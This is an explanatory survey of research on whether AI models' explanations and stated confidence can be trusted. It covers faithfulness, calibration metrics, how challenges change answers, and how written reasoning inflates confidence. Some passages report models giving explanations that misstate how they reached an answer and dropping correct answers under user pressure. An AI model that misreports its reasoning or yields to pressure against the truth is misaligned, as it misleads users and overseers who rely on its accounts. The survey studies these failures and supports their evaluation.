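# Testing when an AI model's confident explanation should be questioned

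## What it means to question a confident explanation

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually explain their answers. The explanation tends to be fluent whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers have designed experiments to find out when the model or its reader should question an explanation.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on a graduate economics exam and asked them to explain their answers. The models got 62.2% of the answers right. When the problems included a red herring, accuracy fell to 49.1%, but the coherence score for the explanations barely changed, from 0.859 to 0.846. A reader judging by coherence would have had almost no warning that the answers had become worse.

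In an invented case, a parent asks a chatbot how much syrup to give a child who weighs 44 pounds. The labelled dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the syrup contains 20 milligrams per millilitre. The model answers 33 mL and adds: "At 15 mg per kilogram, a weight of 44 calls for 660 mg. The syrup contains 20 mg per mL, and 660 divided by 20 is 33. I am 95% confident." The arithmetic is correct, but the model treated pounds as kilograms. The child weighs about 20 kilograms and needs 300 mg, or 15 mL, so the model's answer is more than twice the right dose.

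The 33 mL is the answer. The lines of arithmetic are the explanation, which some papers call a rationale or a justification. The 95% is a confidence, a number or phrase for how likely an answer is to be correct. A challenge is any prompt or procedure that makes a model or a person reconsider an answer, such as the parent typing "Are you sure?"

### Three things "reliable" can mean

A parent who wonders whether the chatbot is reliable might be asking whether the answer is correct (15 mL), whether each statement in the explanation is true, or whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that actually determined the answer. With small changes to the dose question, one of these can hold while another fails.

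| How the model got its answer | What the explanation contains | Answer correct? | Steps true? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied 15 by 44 | The same multiplication, ending in 33 mL | No | No | Yes |
| Reproduced 15 mL from a near-identical exercise in its training data | "15 mg per kilogram means 15 mL" | Yes | No | No |
| Copied 33 mL from a stray note in the question | A correct conversion to 20 kg and 300 mg, then 33 mL | No | Yes | No |
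| Reproduced 15 mL from a near-identical exercise in its training data | A correct derivation of 15 mL | Yes | Yes | No |

Correct answers with flawed reasoning are not rare. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students with competition experience grade solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models from early 2025. On 146 competition problems with a definite final answer, the models got 117 right, but the graders accepted the reasoning behind only 49.6% of those 117. On the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 correct answers, none with sound reasoning. Newer models may do better, but a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is sound.

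Guo and colleagues test whether every step follows from the problem and the steps before it, which is stricter than testing whether each step is true. An explanation that converts the child's weight correctly and then jumps to 33 mL contains true steps but fails the stricter test at the last line. An explanation that passes at every step, including the last, cannot end in a wrong answer, but someone has to check the steps.

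A false step in an explanation doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) mapped which steps in long model-written reasoning feed into which later ones, and found that 79.6% of errors had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6.0% did feed into the final answer, which was still correct. One mistake in a long derivation is therefore weaker evidence against the answer than it seems.

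Faithfulness is the least intuitive of the three. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computation that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, uses to add two-digit numbers. When they asked the model how it had got the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That method is correct arithmetic, but it was not the process they had traced.

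Sometimes the right answer is unfaithful to the model's written reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) discusses a test in which a researcher plants a mistake in the model's reasoning on a very easy question. The model can follow the mistake to a wrong answer, or ignore it and give the right one. Most users would prefer the right answer, but the written reasoning then no longer accounts for it.

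*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) found only a weak or inconsistent relation between the faithfulness of explanations and the correctness of answers across mathematics and multi-step question answering. It measured unfaithfulness as the degree to which each step and the final answer depend on earlier text that gives them no logical support. Faithful explanations are still useful because they let a reader find the bad step behind a wrong answer, as when a parent reads "weight of 44" and notices the missing unit. A reader who checks the steps of an unfaithful explanation learns nothing about the process that produced the answer.

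*GRACE* (2026) calls a reasoning step unfaithful when it departs from a source text that the model was supposed to use, and finds that 49.5% of solutions with at least one such step still reach the right answer. This definition concerns whether the model kept to the text, not what determined its answer. Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, because an explanation can persuade people and still miss the computation behind the output. Nobody can observe that computation directly in full, so all tests of faithfulness rely on proxies.

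### Explanations before and after the answer

An explanation that a model writes before its answer is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. One written after the answer is called a post-hoc explanation. Models generate text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, so a trace can shape the answer that follows. *CRAFT* (2026) describes this as sampling a trace given the question, then sampling an answer given both the question and the trace. A post-hoc explanation cannot influence the answer in this way because the answer has already been written.

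A reasoning trace may not shape the answer that follows it. Cox and colleagues tested five small open models on four kinds of questions with two possible answers, and read the models' internal activity just before the trace began. On most of the tasks, a simple classifier could predict the final answer well from this activity. It did worst on logical deduction, where the trace also raised accuracy the most. A trace is therefore sometimes a post-hoc explanation even though it comes before the answer, and this is more common when the question is easy for the model.

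Users may not see a model's reasoning trace. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) study only the displayed justification and exclude any hidden chain of thought, because readers can judge only what they can see.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

The 95% in the syrup example is self-reported confidence, a number the model wrote in its output. A researcher could instead use the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer (answer-token likelihood), or sample the question many times and count how often the same answer comes back (agreement). These measures can differ a good deal. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses that a model can have well-calibrated word probabilities and badly calibrated self-reports, or the reverse. Saying that "the model was confident" therefore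 means little unless the reader knows how the confidence was measured.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Discrimination is how well a confidence score, or a judge, separates correct answers from incorrect ones. People easily confuse the two, but an example with only ten answers can show the difference.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, attaches 70% confidence to every answer, and gets seven right. Its calibration is perfect because its confidence matches its accuracy, but it has no discrimination, so a user can't tell from the confidence whether a particular answer is right or wrong. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) states formally that a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy has a calibration error of zero.

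Calibration also depends on which questions are grouped together. If five of the ten were about geography, all answered correctly, and five were about doses, with two answered correctly, the 70% confidence would still match the accuracy over the whole set. But it would be 30 points too low for geography and 30 points too high for doses.

The opposite failure is also possible, where a model is poorly calibrated but its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model gives the seven right answers 99% and the three wrong ones 95%, its confidence is far too high overall, but questioning every answer below 97% catches all three errors.

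Researchers disagree about whether to prioritise calibration or discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense favour calibration for deployed systems, because a ranking alone does not give users a meaningful number. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want evaluators to put discrimination first. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and found that reducing errors to 5% by withholding the least confident answers meant withholding 52% of the correct ones. Discrimination is the better priority for deciding which explanations to question. Past results can show that answers labelled "95%" are right only 70% of the time, and evaluators can then correct the label, but relabelling cannot separate two answers with the same score.

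The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) generally found no clear difference between the distributions of models' confidence in their own right and wrong answers.

### What a challenge can do to an answer

After a challenge, an answer can stay right, stay wrong, change from right to wrong, or change from wrong to right. The fix rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, and the break rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted all four outcomes for open models that had to revise their own answers without new evidence.

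| | Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right stays right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right becomes wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong becomes right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong stays wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Fix rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Break rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The two models have equal fix rates, and the larger model has a much lower break rate. Yet the larger model lost accuracy while the smaller one gained a lot, because they started at different levels of accuracy. The smaller model began with only 17.4% of its answers right, so it had few right answers to break and many wrong ones to fix. The larger model began with 89.3% right, so even with its lower break rate, it broke more answers than it fixed.

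*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) turns this into a rule. If p is the share of answers that are right before the challenge, the change in accuracy is (1 − p) × fix rate − p × break rate. The challenge therefore raises accuracy only if the fix rate exceeds the break rate multiplied by p/(1 − p). That multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a break rate above about 5% lowers accuracy even if the challenge fixes every error. In Zhang's second case, the fix rate was 35% but had to exceed about 46%.

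### Why always doubting and never doubting both fail

A reader who never doubts a model has a break rate and a fix rate of zero. This can look respectable because, as Zhu and colleagues observe, if a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts everything it says is also right 90% of the time. But that reader catches none of the model's errors, including the one given to the parent with the syrup.

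Doubting every answer catches that error, but it also puts every right answer at risk. Zhang found that revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on the yes/no reading questions and in 10 of 28 on school mathematics. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, self-correction by five models spoiled 342 answers and improved 233. Most of the spoiled answers (69.6%) came from the model finding fault with a correct answer. The harm was greatest on easy questions, as one would expect from Reitich's rule.

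Newer models still have this problem. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a simulator's errors matter for a technical recommendation, then has them review their choices. On review, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two.

Adding the same caution to every answer also fails. If a model attaches "I may be wrong" to every dose it calculates, the warning doesn't help the parent judge whether a particular dose is wrong. Challenges should be calibrated, meaning that they become more likely as the chance of error rises.

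Even when a challenge correctly identifies a wrong answer, the model may not correct it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told models whether their first answer to a four-choice question was right, without revealing the correct choice. A model that guessed among the other three choices would correct 33.3% of its errors, and most of the five models did worse. A low fix rate can therefore mean that the model failed to find its errors, or that it had no better answer to give.

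### Who does the questioning

A model can question its own explanation without the user asking. It may write a doubtful step, then point out the problem a few lines later and change course, or its operator may build in an automatic second pass of the kind Zhang studied. Either way, the model gets no new evidence, so a model that mistook pounds for kilograms has to find its error using the same information.

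A user can question a confident explanation by asking the model again or by checking the steps themselves. Asking "Are you sure?" gives the model no new evidence, but it does put pressure on it. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) suspect that training on human approval teaches models to treat such a question as a sign that they were wrong. They regard abandoning a right answer and sticking to a wrong one as equally damaging to trust. However, their scoring does not separate harmful changes from helpful ones, since it awards one point when a right answer becomes wrong and one point when a wrong answer becomes right. Out of 200 questions, a model that starts with 120 right answers and changes 20 of them to wrong ones gets the same score as a model that starts with 100 right answers and corrects 20 wrong ones.

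A second model can also question the explanation or supply a rival solution. Reitich gave one model's worked solutions to another, which then solved the same 500 arithmetic problems again. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. After seeing Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Llama was much the stronger model on these problems. A user who asks a second chatbot about the syrup will seldom know which chatbot is better at working out doses.

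## Measuring a model's confidence against its accuracy

The chatbot in the syrup example wrote "95%" beside a wrong dose. To find out whether such numbers help a reader decide which answers to question, a researcher needs to get a confidence for each of many answers, then score those confidences against whether the answers were right. The choice of method at each step affects the result.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence

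| Method | What the researcher does | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token likelihood | Combines the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer | Word probabilities | Nothing beyond the answer itself |
| Probability of "yes" | Asks the model whether its answer is correct, then compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" | Word probabilities | One short extra call |
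| Stated number or phrase | Asks the model to write down how confident it is | Text only | A few extra words |
| Agreement | Asks the same question several times and counts matching answers | Text only | One full answer per sample |

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each one a probability. The simplest version of answer-token likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, point out that this penalises long answers. Two tokens at 95% each multiply to about 90%, but ten multiply to about 60%. The geometric mean corrects for length and gives 95% in both cases.

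The likelihood a model assigns to an answer depends partly on the wording. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) notes that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the model has to divide its probability between them. A correct answer can therefore have a low likelihood because the model had many ways to phrase it. Written reasoning also distorts the measure, as the next section explains. Commercial providers often restrict access to token probabilities, according to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

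For the second method, Welch and colleagues show the model its own answer, ask "Is the above answer correct?" and compute:

confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model assigns a 60% probability to "yes", 20% to "no" and the remaining 20% to other words, the confidence is 60 / (60 + 20) = 75%. The weakness is that the same model judges its own answer and may repeat its mistake.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number requires no special access, so it works with any chatbot. However, the numbers are often too high to be informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give a number close to the maximum more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. The model may still have better information than it reports. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness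 Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but the confidence they stated was almost unrelated to it. Steering the stated number towards the internal signal improved the number's calibration.

Agreement between samples can also be measured from the model's text alone. If seven of ten samples say 33 mL, the confidence in that answer is 70%. More samples require more computation, but using only a few gives a coarse score. The method also fails whenever the model makes the same mistake every time, since ten samples that all give a wrong dose of 33 mL score 100%, the same as ten that all give the right dose.

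### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%.

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 60% | 2 | 3 | 40% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence. It takes the gap between the average confidence and the share right in each bin, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin:

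ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Here the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, and each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.15. The result depends on how the researcher draws the bins. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin, so their ECE figures are not directly comparable.

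The Brier score needs no bins. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.81. The total for the ten answers is 2.25, which gives a Brier score of 0.225, where lower scores are better.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them, the wrong answer does in 2, and the other 10 are ties, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. Ranking answers at random would give 0.5, and ranking every right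 answer above every wrong one would give 1.

Relabeling the 90% answers as 80% and the 60% answers as 40% reduces ECE to zero and improves the Brier score to 0.20, but AUROC stays at 0.71 because the ranking is the same.

### The prediction rejection ratio

A user who can check only some answers would start with the least confident ones. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how well this works. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) imagine a human correcting a model's answers and plot the error that remains as the human corrects more of them.

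In the example, the error starts at 40%. Handing over the five answers at 60% confidence brings it down to 10%, and handing over the rest brings it to zero. Handing over answers in a random order would lower the error in a straight line. In a perfect order, the four wrong answers would come first, and the error would reach zero after 40% of the answers. The areas under these curves are 0.15 for the model's confidence, 0.20 for the random order and 0.08 for the perfect one.

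PRR = (random − model) / (random − perfect) = (0.20 − 0.15) / (0.20 − 0.08) = 0.42

A PRR of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means a random one. A negative PRR means the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

For answers that are either right or wrong, this version of PRR always equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it gives the same information as AUROC on a different scale. PRR is more useful when quality comes in degrees, as with translations. Some researchers measure only part of the curve. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses only the first half because rejecting more than half of all answers is seldom practical. In the example, this cut-off would lower PRR from 0.42 to 0.36, so figures from papers with different cut-offs are hard to compare.

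Welch and colleagues used PRR to compare three of the four methods on models that read images as well as text. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered mathematical questions about images without writing out its reasoning, the probability of "yes" had a PRR of 0.47, answer-token likelihood 0.43, and agreement across ten samples 0.35. Agreement required the most computation and ranked answers worst on all four datasets. The order of the methods changes when the model writes out its reasoning.

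### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a model's chance of being right is q, and it reports p. Its expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, so the model gets its best expected score by reporting p = q. If it has a 70% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. A scoring rule is called proper if the honest report gets the best expected score.

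Squaring the difference is essential because a penalty equal to the plain difference between confidence and outcome would reward exaggeration. A model with a 70% chance of being right would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. The same objection applies to the linear confidence score in Saadat and Nemzer's Certainty Robustness Benchmark. ECE is not proper either, because a model can get a perfect score of zero by stating the same confidence for every answer.

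A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the scoring influences the model's answers, for instance because developers train it on the score. The *ConfidenceBench* prompt asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and doesn't mention how the researchers will score it. There, the rule ensures only that the benchmark doesn't favour models that exaggerate their confidence.

### Stated confidence in commercial models

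ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished four-choice questions to 15 commercial models, three times each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books and facts that someone would have to have been there to know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The last column below follows from the accuracy alone. It gives the Brier score that each model would have got by stating its overall accuracy every time.

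| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

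Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score, but Gemini's is due more to its higher accuracy. Claude's confidence levels improved more on the score it would have got by using the same confidence for every answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored just as well with a constant confidence of 69%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better with a constant 55%.

A guesser who picks an option at random and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875, where lower is better. Five of the 15 models do worse. This is a harsh test for Claude Opus 4.1, since the guesser's score is low only because random guesses are so predictably wrong. Opus 4.1 did score better than it would have by reporting the same confidence every time, so its confidence carried some information.

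Larger models had lower Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, though part of that advantage may again come from accuracy. Newer models were not always better, and Flash-Lite was among the most recent Google models in the test. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. That is close to the best models, but one person's score is weak evidence of how people in general would do.

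### The same answers under different prompts

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared text-only methods on two recent models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Both models answered the same 100 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset. After the researchers checked the answer key and dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek had nine errors and Sonnet had eight.

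| How the confidence was obtained | DeepSeek AUROC | DeepSeek ECE | Sonnet AUROC | Sonnet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| Number stated in a second call | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |

The stated confidence numbers separated right answers from wrong ones well, much better than *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* would suggest, since it generally found no clear difference. The two studies used different models and questions, and the new sample is small. Each of DeepSeek's nine errors accounts for a ninth of the pairs behind its AUROC, so one or two unusual errors could change the figure noticeably.

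Agreement between answers did worst, partly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three further answers matched the original for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Combining agreement and stated confidence in an average did not reliably improve the results.

Meyer and colleagues then kept every answer fixed and asked for the confidence again with two new prompts. One reworded the request, and the other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. The stated confidence differed from that in the original second call by 4 to 8 percentage points on average.

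Shifts of this size matter when a system acts on a threshold. Suppose a company sends every answer below 80% confidence to a human. Depending on the model and the prompt, the new wording would have changed that decision for four to nine of the 99 answers. For DeepSeek, the reworded prompt would have changed nine decisions, equal to the number of errors the model made. DeepSeek ran at a setting that removes most random variation, so the wording probably caused its shifts. Sonnet ran at its provider's default setting, so some of its shifts may be due to chance.

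No prompt was best for both models. The reworded prompt raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927. It therefore makes sense to report calibration for each combination of model, dataset and prompt, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) does, rather than as a fixed property of the model.

Errors in the scoring or the answer key can also distort the results. Automatic scoring marked "Hazell" wrong because the key listed "James Hazell", and the key gave the tennis player Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam titles when he won eight. Correcting these errors and dropping the disputed question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 90.9% and Sonnet's from 88% to 91.9%. Without the corrections, confident right answers would have counted as overconfident errors. However, the researchers rechecked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers marked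 right would have remained.

They also had DeepSeek write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. Sonnet compared the 100 claims with Wikipedia without seeing the confidences and marked 20 as contradicted. The researchers reviewed those 20 verdicts and overturned 15. After this review, Wikipedia supported 83 claims, contradicted five and didn't settle 12. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. The gap is in the right direction, but few readers would take 83% as a warning, and five contradicted claims are too few to estimate the gap precisely.

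### Self-evaluation since 2022

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic did much to develop the idea of asking a model to judge its own answers. They mostly tested base models, which have learned only to continue text, with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest models gave each letter matched their accuracy well. The models had more trouble judging their own free-form answers, and without examples in the prompt, they usually put the probability that an answer was true near 50%. Adding examples helped, mainly by improving calibration rather than discrimination.

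Most people now use models that developers have trained further, often on human feedback. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested such a model and found its probabilities badly calibrated. Flattening all the probabilities by the same factor largely fixed this, but doing so requires token probabilities, which many commercial providers now restrict. They also tried training models to write out in words how likely they were to answer correctly, but dropped the approach when early experiments showed no major gains. Having models write their confidence as a number has since become a standard way to test commercial models, and Meyer and colleagues got useful numbers without giving the models any examples.

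The 2022 results also suggested that larger models judge themselves better. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) question this in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*. They tested five models, from Ministral-3-3B (3 billion parameters) to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on general knowledge, academic subjects and medical entrance exams. Their main measure, "CalAUC", is an AUROC, so despite its name it measures discrimination, not calibration.

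In the simplest test, the model gave one answer and then judged it, and the researchers measured the probability it gave to "yes". Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.73 on general knowledge, 0.66 on academic subjects and 0.67 on medicine. GPT-4.1 answered more accurately on all three but had lower AUROCs of 0.71, 0.62 and 0.64. GPT-OSS-120B, with 120 billion parameters, was at chance on all three, so size did not guarantee useful self-evaluation.

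The claim that discrimination is stable across model sizes is less well supported. It relies on the best of nine scoring methods for each model and dataset, and the researchers chose the best method using the same questions on which they report results. Even then, AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.74, which is far from reliable. The prompt also asked whether the answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a low probability of "yes" might reflect something other than doubt that the answer was correct.

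In one variation, Kapikiran and colleagues showed the model four of its own answers along with "none of the above", and treated the probability of that option as a sign of doubt. For GPT-4.1 and Ministral, this raised AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons and barely affected accuracy. In 2022, by contrast, replacing a real option with "none of the above" had harmed both accuracy and calibration. The results may differ because the older models had to choose that option as their answer, whereas Kapikiran and colleagues never let the model choose it.

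### Whether the wording matches the uncertainty

Most explanations don't state a numerical confidence level, so readers have to judge confidence from wording such as "the dose is 33 mL" or "it is probably 33 mL". *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this wording matches the model's internal uncertainty, a match it calls "faithful calibration". This is separate from the faithfulness of an explanation.

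Their procedure first has another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, split a response into separate claims and rate how decisively the response words each one, from 0 to 1. These ratings correlated moderately with human ratings, at about 0.67. The researchers then sample 20 more responses to the same question. Gemini checks whether each of them supports the claim, and the share that do, with unclear cases counting as half, serves as the model's internal confidence. The score for a response is:

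faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

If the model's answer gives the dose as 33 mL without hedging, its decisiveness is 1. If 12 of the 20 further responses support 33 mL and eight contradict it, internal confidence is 0.6, and the answer scores 0.6. A hedged answer with a decisiveness of 0.6 would get a perfect score, even though the dose is wrong. So would an unhedged answer of 33 mL if all 20 responses repeated it. The test measures whether the model's wording matches its internal confidence, so, like checking agreement between responses, it can't detect a mistake that the model repeats consistently.

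Liu and colleagues calculate the overall score by averaging across ten levels of internal confidence, so that the many answers on which a model is very sure don't dominate. A model that is always fully decisive gets about 0.5. Across ten datasets, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 when the prompt included nothing about uncertainty. They often wrote decisively even when their sampled answers were inconsistent. Simple instructions to express uncertainty raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even with the best instruction chosen for each dataset.

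Two methods designed to bring confidence closer to accuracy made the wording much worse. On one trivia dataset, one cut GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.13, and the other cut it to 0.21. A third method, which rescales the model's probabilities, had mixed effects.

The proposed remedy is a system instruction, which is text that the model receives before the user's question. The most effective version describes the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging phrases. On the same trivia dataset, it raised GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Instructions with only the hedging examples reached 0.69, so most of the gain did not depend on the description. Accuracy stayed about the same across the datasets. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple instruction 83% of the time, though this doesn't show that the judges could tell right answers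 from wrong ones.

A model can also get a higher score by hedging every claim, not just the uncertain ones. Under the score's formula, a model that worded every claim with the same decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75, as high as GPT-4o-Mini did with the new instruction. A separate check of how decisiveness varies with internal confidence is needed to tell whether the model hedged the claims it was less sure of.

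## How writing an explanation changes the model's confidence

When a model answers without writing out its reasoning, the probabilities of its answer words often separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Many current models write out their reasoning first, which tends to make them more accurate on hard questions. Writing out the reasoning also raises the probability of the answer words, even when the answer is wrong.

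### How the answer becomes predictable

Welch and colleagues call the cause implicit answer conditioning. In the syrup example, suppose the model gives "33 mL" a probability of 30% before writing anything. It then writes that a weight of 44 calls for 660 mg, and that 660 divided by 20 is 33. After that text, almost any other answer would be odd, so the probability of "33 mL" rises to 99%, even though the model hasn't checked the units. The probability now reflects how well the answer fits the preceding reasoning, so it can be high even when both are wrong.

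The confidence shift is the score with reasoning minus the score without it:

shift = score(answer | question, reasoning) − score(answer | question)

In the example, the shift is 69 percentage points. The signature of implicit answer conditioning is that the average shift is positive and roughly the same for right and wrong answers:

average shift for right answers ≈ average shift for wrong answers

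Reasoning harms discrimination when it shifts confidence by amounts that vary between answers for reasons unrelated to correctness. Suppose a right answer starts at 70% and gains 10 points, while a wrong one starts at 50% and gains 40. The wrong answer now ranks higher, 90% to 80%. The average gains for right and wrong answers can still be equal if another right answer gains 40 points and another wrong one gains 10. Equal average gains alone wouldn't harm discrimination. If reasoning added exactly 20 points to every answer, the ranking would stay the same.

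Models often reach their answer well before they stop reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) interrupted five reasoning models at each step and asked for a trial answer. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the trial answer first matched the final one. Welch and colleagues also cut reasoning traces short at successive points and measured the probability of the model's eventual answer at each point. On mathematical questions about images, this probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

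### Vision-language models with and without reasoning

Welch and colleagues tested four open vision-language models: Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, and Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets. MathVista has mathematical problems about images, OK-VQA has questions about photographs that require outside knowledge, MMMU-Pro-Vision has expert-level exam questions, and Oxford-IIIT Pet has questions about the breed of a cat or dog. The pet questions were a control, since reasoning should do little to help a model recognise a breed.

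Each model answered once directly and once after being told to think step by step. The researchers also compared the ordinary 8B model with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason before it answers. The table gives the results on MathVista. All rows except accuracy show PRR scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one.

| Measure | Ordinary model, direct answer | Ordinary model, told to reason | Reasoning-trained model |
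|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer per question | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Sequence probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.413 | 0.171 | −0.056 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Agreement across ten samples | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Sequence probability is the simplest form of answer-token likelihood. Another form, mean token entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged across the answer, so low entropy counts as high confidence. For the reasoning-trained model, both measures ranked answers about as well as chance, while agreement went from the worst measure to the best.

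The reasoning-trained model was still the better choice for a user on MathVista. It made far fewer errors, so it improved on another score Welch and colleagues used, which combines accuracy with ranking, even when sequence probability was the confidence measure. However, its likelihoods were almost useless for finding the remaining errors.

Telling the models to reason lowered the PRR of sequence probability in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. It raised the PRR of agreement for all four models on three of the datasets, but lowered it for all four on pet breeds, where Qwen3-VL-8B's dropped from 0.525 to 0.264. Agreement is therefore a good replacement for sequence probability when a task calls for reasoning, but a doubtful one when the task is mainly to recognize what is in an image.

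Welch and colleagues found that longer traces went with lower confidence, even after they controlled for whether the answer was correct. This counts against the simpler explanation that long text makes models more confident. Likelihood was higher when the trace mentioned the final answer more often. This held among wrong answers too, whereas agreement and the probability of "yes" had almost no relation to the number of mentions.

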